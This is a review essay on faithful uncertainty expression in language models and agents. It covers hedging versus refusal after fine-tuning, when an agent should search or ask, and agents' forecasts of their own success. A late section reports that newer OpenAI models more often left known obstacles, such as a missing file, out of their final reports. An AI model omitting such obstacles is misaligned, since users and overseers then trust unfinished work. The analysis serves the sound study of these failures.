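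Ji and colleagues wanted models to hedge instead of refusing, but many of the confident errors became refusals. Their published averages let us separate hedging from refusal. All figures in the table are percentages of questions, and the last three columns are net changes.

| Model | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Errors replaced by refusals | Errors now hedged | Right answers lost |
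|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 | 22.3 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 | 29.1 | 11.5 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 | 23.5 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 1.2 |

For Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral, about two-thirds of the improvement came from refusing to answer. The models lost few correct answers, so the abstention was fairly efficient, but the method only partly produces the hedged answers that Yona and colleagues hope for.

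### Rewarding a model for judging its own hedges

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (June 2026), Liu, Caciularu and colleagues split the task in two. They first trained a model to put a confidence number beside each sentence. A second model then replaced the numbers with hedges that suited the text and its audience.

The researchers train the model with GRPO. The main reward depends on how closely each number matches the model's intrinsic confidence, which they estimate by sampling. They also give smaller rewards for correctness, accurate confidence and format. Like Bereket and Leskovec, they leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

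The new part is a question to the model about its own performance. For each response, the model predicts what share of its confidence numbers will prove close to its intrinsic confidence, and the researchers compute

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If a response is more faithful than the group average, the method multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. Suppose two such responses are equally faithful, with 80% of their numbers close to their targets. If the model predicted 80% for one, Z is 1 and that part of its advantage doubles. If it predicted 10% for the other, Z is 0.51 and the multiplier is 1.51. Training therefore favours faithful responses whose faithfulness the model also predicted accurately.

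The researchers trained on 2,000 PopQA questions, half from those where the model rated its own hedging best and half from those where it rated its hedging worst. They tested on ten datasets, including mathematics and science, using a revised version of cMFG that depends less on how a model's intrinsic confidence is distributed. The table gives averages.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, faithfulness | Accuracy | Qwen3-8B, faithfulness | Accuracy |
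|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompts | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Fine-tuning on hedged samples | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without Z | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning with Z | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| The same, with numbers turned into hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The small trained models matched their wording to their consistency better than two much larger models given MetaFaith prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, which scored 0.70 and 0.61. On PopQA, the improvement held at every level of intrinsic confidence, which hedging every answer equally could not have achieved.

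Of these methods, this one has the best evidence, but some of the comparisons are fragile. The ten scores behind Llama's 0.60 are identical to those published in MetaFaith, which used the original cMFG and the best of several prompts for each dataset, so Llama's row may not be comparable with the others. The gain from the extra feedback ranged from 0.07 for Llama to 0.32 for Qwen. Without that feedback, Qwen scored 0.75 on PopQA but very low on several other datasets. Qwen's accuracy fell to 23% when the researchers picked the training questions at random, so the method seems sensitive to details.

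Reinforcement learning can also close the gap between a model's wording and its internal uncertainty by changing how consistent its answers are. Fine-tuning on hedged samples is meant to leave the answers unchanged, but this method also rewards correct answers, and Llama's accuracy rose by ten points. The change seems to have been an improvement, because intrinsic confidence also predicted correctness more accurately afterwards in both models. However, the hedges now describe the retrained model's uncertainty and don't recover the signal from pretraining that Yona and colleagues want to preserve.

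### Examples of doubt go out of date

Pretrained models learn from text that mostly sounds authoritative, and they seldom hedge, so developers usually have to teach them to with examples. Yona and colleagues point out that these examples are fixed, while the right hedge depends on what the model knows at the time. Suppose a model gives a certain date in six samples out of ten, and its developers write a training example that says "probably". If later training leads the model to give the same date ten times out of ten, the example teaches it to express doubt it doesn't have. Similarly, a confidently worded example about a fact the model doesn't know teaches it to express confidence it doesn't have.

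Eikema and colleagues reduce this problem by taking the hedges from the model they are about to train. Generating the data took 15 hours and training one model took about two and a half hours on a single processor, so developers of small models could repeat the process after each update. In reinforcement learning, researchers can measure consistency on the model's current answers throughout training, so the labels stay current as the model changes. Steering and prompting don't require examples of the right hedge for each fact.

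The more serious risk is that the model learns to hedge based on features of the question, such as a rare name, rather than its own uncertainty. Yona and colleagues list this as an open problem. One test would be to teach the model new facts about obscure people after its hedging training. Its hedges about those people should disappear if they are based on its uncertainty, and remain if they are based on how rare the names are.

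### An ambiguous question or an unknown fact

The wording of a hedge can show whether a fact is unknown or a question is ambiguous, which a confidence number does not show. In 2024, Yona and colleagues illustrated this with two questions. A model asked when the first Harry Potter film came out should say which release it means: "If you mean the global premiere date, the answer is 4 November 2001." A model asked when an airline first served a meal should express doubt about the fact: "I'm not sure, but I think it was in 1908."

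Their 2026 paper adds a third source of uncertainty, doubt about how the model's training is meant to make it behave. They call for methods that trace uncertainty to its source so that the model can choose the right wording.

The experiments provide little evidence about how models express doubt caused by ambiguous questions, because most researchers try to exclude such questions. The 2024 study still included one that asked who produced *Right Now*, and a model that had been shown examples of hedging replied that several songs and projects have that title. So models can sometimes name the source of their doubt, but a score that compares only two numbers gives them no credit for it.

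The wording that Eikema and colleagues chose makes it harder to see where the model's uncertainty comes from. "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director" sounds like a judgement based on evidence about the film, but it only indicates that the model's answers vary. "I don't remember clearly, but it may have been Bryan Elsley" would be closer to the truth.

In October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the results of asking leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but in a handful of cases a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent over time. A user who asked only once would have had no sign of the inconsistency, which faithful wording could have revealed. Some useful qualifications, however, have nothing to do with consistency.

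But Full Fact also found chatbots presenting outdated information as current, and describing rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A chatbot could give such an answer consistently, and its intrinsic confidence would then be high. These answers lack caveats such as "this may have changed" or "it depends where you live". Adding them requires information about the question as well as about the model's own consistency.

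### How readers take a hedge

Faithfulness depends on what readers understand, but these experiments mostly use language models in place of readers. Liu and colleagues found that the MetaFaith judge's scores had a correlation of 0.67 with people's ratings of common hedges, compared with only 0.21 for the method from the 2024 study. The low correlation casts doubt on the finer differences in the 2024 results, but not on the finding that models never hedged when given an ordinary prompt. Eikema and colleagues' judge had a correlation of 0.92 with human labels, but the researchers had assigned those labels themselves, using their own scale.

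People also read the same hedge differently, so "likely" may suggest 55% to one reader and 75% to another. Changing the list of hedges made almost no difference to how well OLMo 2 learned to use them (0.80 instead of 0.78), but the choice could matter more for readers. Eikema and colleagues suggest keeping a number inside the system and choosing words to fit how each user reads them. The two-step method from 2026 would allow this without retraining.

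Yona and colleagues consider the objection that people prefer confident answers and may see constant hedging as incompetence. They reply that their proposal concerns facts, not creative work, and that a model can flag a single date or line of code without hedging the whole answer. Such selective hedging would be less annoying, but users might still choose a model that doesn't hedge.

The human evaluations don't show whether people prefer hedged answers to plain, confident ones, because neither compared the two. Annotators preferred responses written with MetaFaith prompts 83% of the time, but the alternatives came from a model that the researchers had also asked to express uncertainty. In the 2026 study, raters found the new method's hedges more natural than those from fine-tuning in 98% of comparisons and more helpful in 95%, but the fine-tuned model's hedges were repetitive, which made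 them easier to beat.

There is better evidence that hedges change what people do. One example is the large difference in reliance between "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and "I am certain it's". Yona, Aharoni and Geva also cite a 2024 user study by Kim and colleagues, which suggested that hedges can reduce overreliance on a model when people are looking for information. But relying less on a model helps only if people rely less on its wrong answers than on its right ones.

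*From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan et al., 2025) reviewed 40 methods for measuring language models' uncertainty and found that researchers had rarely tested whether the methods help people make decisions. It also examined the 22 benchmarks that at least two of the methods used. Only one deliberately included uncertainty that more knowledge would not remove, in the form of ambiguous questions. Only two combined a real use, realistic questions and some difficulty for people. One of these is Natural Questions, which several of the faithful-uncertainty studies use. None of the 22 involved serious consequences for a bad decision.

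Accurate probabilities are not always the most helpful ones. Devic and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people performed better with advice whose confidence was deliberately miscalibrated. This may be because people give too little weight to advice, and some exaggeration corrects for that. Other work they cite suggests fitting a system's confidence to how sure the person already is. These studies used older kinds of prediction systems, and a chatbot's fluent explanations may affect people differently. Still, wording that faithfully reports a model's consistency may also not lead to the best decisions.

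Devic and colleagues recommend comparing people who get no advice, people who get advice alone, and people who get the same advice with a statement of uncertainty. To test faithful uncertainty, researchers could run this comparison separately on errors that change when the model is asked again and errors that it repeats every time. Hedges should help people catch the first kind. On the second kind, readers who have learned to trust the model's hedges might do worse than before, because they would take an unhedged answer as a sign that they needn't check.

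## What must confidence do in an agent that works over many steps?

An agent is a model that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as searching the web, running code or changing a database. When a model hedges an answer to a reader, the reader decides whether to check it. An agent has to make many such decisions itself, including when to look something up, which source to believe, and when to stop or ask the user.

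Yona and colleagues argue that a model still needs a way to identify which facts it lacks, even when it can look up any fact with a search engine. In their terms, tools solve a storage problem, because the model no longer has to hold every fact, but they create a control problem, because something has to govern the searching and checking. Developers can put some of this control in the harness, the software that passes the model its inputs and carries out its tool calls. But a harness without access to the model's uncertainty can only follow rules about types of question, such as always searching when the user asks about a person.

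### When to search

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and searching deducts 0.1 points but leads to the right answer 95% of the time. Searching then earns 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 points on average. Answering from memory earns p points on average, where p is the chance that the remembered answer is right, so the agent should search only when p is below 0.85.

To see what self-knowledge adds, suppose the model has a 99% chance of answering correctly from memory on half of its questions and a 50% chance on the other half.

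| Policy | Average value per question |
|---|---|
| Never search | 0.745 |
| Always search | 0.85 |
| Search when confidence is below 85% | 0.92 |

The gain from 0.85 to 0.92 requires discrimination. A model that reported its average of 74.5% for every question would search every time, and one that reported 90% for every question would never search.

If a wrong answer also costs L points, answering from memory is worth p − L(1 − p) and searching is worth 0.85 − 0.05L. The agent should then search when

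p < 0.95 − 0.1 ÷ (1 + L)

With a penalty of 3, the threshold rises from 85% to 92.5%. The threshold also depends on the quality of the search. If a search would find an obscure fact only 55% of the time, searching is worth 0.45 without a penalty, so a model with a 50% chance of being right does better to rely on its memory.

Yona and colleagues cite four studies from 2025 and 2026 in which search agents lacked this kind of self-awareness and systematically searched too much. In the example above, each search for a fact the model already knows wastes 0.14 points. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence of waste by comparing ordinary search agents with agents trained by another group's method, which penalises excessive searching. Two of the three small models lost no accuracy with the penalty on any of three question sets, so some of the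 searches it discouraged had probably added nothing. The third model lost 5 to 11 percentage points.

Benchmarks that grade only final answers can hide this problem. An agent that searches every time may rarely hallucinate because its search engine is good, and its lack of self-knowledge shows only when the search fails or returns something unexpected.

### When a source disagrees, and when to ask

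Confidence also determines whether a model should change its answer when a source contradicts it. Suppose a model is 90% sure that a film came out in 1994, and a web page that is right 80% of the time gives 1995. If one of the two dates must be right, the odds for 1994 start at 9 to 1. The page is four times as likely to give 1995 if that date is right as it is if 1994 is right, so the odds fall to 9 to 4, or about 69%. The model should keep its answer and mention the doubt. If it had started at 60%, its confidence would fall to about 27%, and it should switch.

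A model that accepts whatever a search returns will replace true beliefs with false ones. Even a model that weighs evidence correctly can go wrong if it is too confident in an error. If it were 99% confident in the wrong date, it would need four independent pages of this quality to change its answer, and pages that copy one another would not count as independent.

An agent can use a similar calculation to decide whether to ask the user. If it has a 10% chance of booking the wrong date on a $300 nonrefundable ticket, booking without asking costs $30 on average, so a short question is worthwhile. If the airline allows free cancellation, the agent can reasonably book first and check afterwards. The same confidence can therefore justify different actions, depending on how hard a mistake is to undo.

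### Twenty steps at 95%

If an agent takes 20 independent steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To reach 90% overall, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time. Overconfidence also compounds. If the agent estimated its chance of success at 97% per step, it would expect to complete the task 54% of the time, so overestimating each step by two percentage points would lead it to overestimate the whole task by 18.

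Real steps are not independent. An agent that misreads a request may carry out every later step competently on the wrong task. Suppose each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time. If the steps always succeed or fail together, the whole task succeeds 95% of the time. If exactly one step fails in every run, and it is equally likely to be any of the 20, the task never succeeds. Perfect calibration on single steps is compatible with any overall success rate from 0% to 95%, so an agent needs a separate estimate for the task as a whole.

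Many steps can also be repeated. Suppose the agent notices 80% of its failed steps, never raises a false alarm, and can retry a noticed failure once, with the same 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds 98.8% of the time, and the chance of completing all 20 rises from 36% to about 79%. So recognising errors during the work can help more than a modest improvement in skill, as long as the agent can undo what it did.

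### A framework for whole tasks

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, set out a general description of uncertainty in such tasks. They treat a run as a series of turns. In turn i, the agent takes an action Aᵢ and receives an observation Oᵢ, such as a customer's reply or a database record. The environment state Eᵢ holds the record of the conversation so far and the contents of the database, which the agent can see only through its tools. If U is entropy, the uncertainties add up:

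U(run) = U(E₀, O₀) + Σ [U(Aᵢ | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁) + U(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, Eᵢ)]

The first term covers the task and the user's opening request. The sum covers the agent's actions and the observations it receives in response. Most research on language models measures only one part of this total uncertainty, that of a single answer given the question. Methods for step-by-step reasoning combine the action terms, for example by averaging them or taking the largest, but leave out the observations. Oh and colleagues want total uncertainty to be higher, on average, in runs that fail than in runs that succeed.

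The total doesn't always behave this way. Suppose a customer wants to fly on one of four equally likely dates. An agent that guesses has an action uncertainty of ln 4. An agent that always asks for the date has no uncertainty about its action, receives a reply whose uncertainty is ln 4, and then books the right date. Both totals are ln 4, but the agent that asks always succeeds, while the one that guesses succeeds a quarter of the time.

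Oh and colleagues identify four challenges, one of which is that a good method must show uncertainty falling when an agent gathers information, as well as growing when errors carry forward. Most existing methods model only the growth. They tested a simple average of action uncertainty on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools and follows company policy to handle requests from a customer played by another language model. The average did not meaningfully separate successful runs from failed ones. On telecom tasks, uncertainty fell more steeply towards the end of failed runs than towards the end of successful ones.

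It is also hard to choose a measure of the agent's own uncertainty, because the usual methods all work less well over a long run. Oh and colleagues argue that token probabilities become less informative when combined over long texts, that repeating a whole run many times takes too much compute, and that stated confidence becomes inflated as the record of the work grows and fills with noisy results. The table shows how well three measures, each combined over the whole run, predicted success or failure.

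| Agent and tasks | Success rate | AUROC, probability of the text | AUROC, token entropy | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Only GPT-4.1's telecom results showed a statistically significant correlation with the outcome. Kimi-K2.5 failed so few telecom tasks that its AUROC there means little. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) excludes telecom tasks from its own tests because modern agents succeed at nearly all of them.

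The agent also has to deal with uncertainty about what other people and systems will do, and its own probabilities are a poor guide to this. Oh and colleagues had the agent's model estimate how likely each of a simulated customer's messages was. Its estimates differed markedly from the probabilities given by the model that had written the messages. Real customers would probably be harder to predict.

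The remaining challenge is a shortage of detailed tests. Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 agent benchmarks and found only four that judged every turn. Labelling each turn takes a lot of work, because runs can exceed a hundred steps and a person may need a couple of hours to understand a task's rules before starting.

Oh and colleagues suggest that if uncertainty rises after a coding agent makes a change, the agent could undo the change and try another approach. They point out, however, that high uncertainty may only mean that several next steps are equally good. With signals as weak as those in the table, an agent that followed this rule would often undo good work.

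### Confidence after a search and after running code

The kind of tool an agent uses seems to affect its confidence. Xuan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on factual questions with a search tool and on maths problems with a code interpreter. They measured its average confidence on questions it got wrong under three conditions: with no tool, when prompted to use the tool, and after reinforcement learning to use it.

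| Questions and tool | No tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA, search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024, code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025, code | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500, code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Models' confidence in wrong answers rose when they used search and fell when they ran code. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, and the model may mistake passages that share words with the question for evidence. The act of searching may also make the model more certain.

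This is plausible, but the experiment used search only for facts and code only for maths, so we can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the subject. Higher confidence in wrong answers also doesn't necessarily mean worse calibration overall. Training with search raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 16% to 43%, so the gap between average confidence and accuracy probably narrowed. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by 9 points and confidence in wrong answers by 11, so the gap hardly changed.

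Changing an agent's tools can also make its confidence wrong, even if the model stays the same. One model trained to search answered 35% of SimpleQA Verified correctly with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and 76% with live web search. A confidence of 90% would overstate its accuracy by 55 points with the Wikipedia copy and by 14 points with web search.

Adding a reward for accurate confidence cut the ECE of a 7-billion-parameter search agent on SimpleQA Verified from 0.44 to 0.15 and raised its AUROC from 0.78 to 0.84, while accuracy stayed at about 41%. The code agent also improved, but its ECE on both sets of AIME problems remained above 0.5.

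### Agents' forecasts of their own success

An agent that could predict failure would let people stop hopeless work early or review only the doubtful results. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which requires changes to several files of a real software project. One copy of a model did the work, and another estimated the first copy's chance of success before, during and after it. The estimating copy could read the project's files but not run code. In a variant of the estimate made after the work, they told it to look for bugs first.

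| Model | Actual success | Forecast after the work | AUROC, before | AUROC, after | AUROC, after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success. Forecasts made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished code, but with only 100 tasks the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code raises the reviewing model's confidence. In one task, a model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not know the exact name of a browser setting. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing the code, which turned out to fail.

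An instruction to look for bugs reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, at a little over twice the cost per task. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered confidence by about the same amount on successes and failures. Adjusting its original forecasts to match past results reduced the ECE much further, to 0.01, but this kind of adjustment can't help anyone choose which results to review. For the other two models, confidence fell more on failures than on successes, which is what a reviewer needs, but the difference could be due to chance.

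Confidence during the work was no better a guide. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, and it fell slightly more in runs that went on to succeed. A rule that stopped the agent when its confidence dropped would have stopped many good runs. Asking three models for a forecast before the work did not solve the problem either. In 87% of cases, all three agreed on whether the attempt would pass, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

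These models are about a year old, but newer evidence also shows overconfidence. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), published in November, tested eight models as embodied agents, which act through a body in a physical or simulated environment. The models first forecast almost complete success, then lowered their forecasts towards the actual result as they worked. Their judgements after the task were more accurate than their forecasts before it, but their confidence also rose, leaving an ECE between 0.09 and 0.35.

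Seeing the work helped these agents more reliably than it helped the coding models. This may be because an embodied agent can observe its surroundings to check whether many of its requirements are met, whereas the coding reviewers could not run the code they were judging. If so, giving a reviewer ways to test the result may help more than asking it to think again.

### Obstacles that agents leave out of their reports

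An agent's final report can mislead even when the agent had the information it needed. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. But *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

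OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception". The card's highlights, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, refer to "known obstacles". The problem therefore differs from most of the missed confessions in OpenAI's 2025 experiment, which came from ambiguous instructions or undetected mistakes. A better internal confidence signal would do little to help when a model knows a file is missing and doesn't mention it. The success of the added instructions also suggests that much of the problem is in how the models report their work.

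This has the same effect on the user as a confident error, because a report that the work is finished gives them no reason to check it. Developers could help prevent this with a program that lists tool-call errors beside the agent's report, since a missing file usually leaves such an error in the record.

### Grading decisions as well as results

An agent can reach a right answer through poor decisions, such as trusting a bad source that happens to be correct. Yona and colleagues therefore propose grading the agent's decisions as well as its answer. An agent would lose points for searching for facts it already knows, or for trusting a source that conflicts with what it knows, even if its final answer is right.

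The decision to search is hard to grade because the right choice depends on the model. Suppose the search that was worth 0.85 is available for a question that one model answers correctly from memory 97% of the time and another 40% of the time. The first model loses 0.12 points on average by searching, and the second loses 0.45 by not searching, so the same answer key can't work for both. An evaluator would have to measure what each model knows by asking it the same questions repeatedly without tools, and do so again after every update.

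Even then, it isn't obvious what should count as knowledge. Consider again the model that always repeats its answers to 100 questions and gets 80 of them right. An evaluator who checks each question separately would say the model should search for the 20 it gets wrong and answer the rest from memory, which would earn 97 points. But if the model can't tell the two groups apart, its best policy is to search for all 100, which earns 85 points rather than 80 from memory. Question-by-question grading would then mark 80 sensible searches as wasteful. It seems fairer to compare an agent with the best policy its signals allow, and to report separately how many points better signals would add.

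An agent may have good reason to search for a fact it already knows, since the fact may have changed after the model's training or the user may want a source. An evaluation could penalize these searches only for facts that don't change, and tell the agent that nobody needs a citation.

Grading longer tasks this way takes much more computation. To find out whether an agent should have asked a question at some point, an evaluator would have to continue the task from there several times with each choice. A single task with twenty decisions, two options for each and ten repetitions of each option would take 400 runs. If each run took 15 minutes, roughly the maximum in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, that would be 100 hours of computation. Evaluators could do fewer runs by grading only the decisions that matter most, such as whether to take an action that the agent can't undo.
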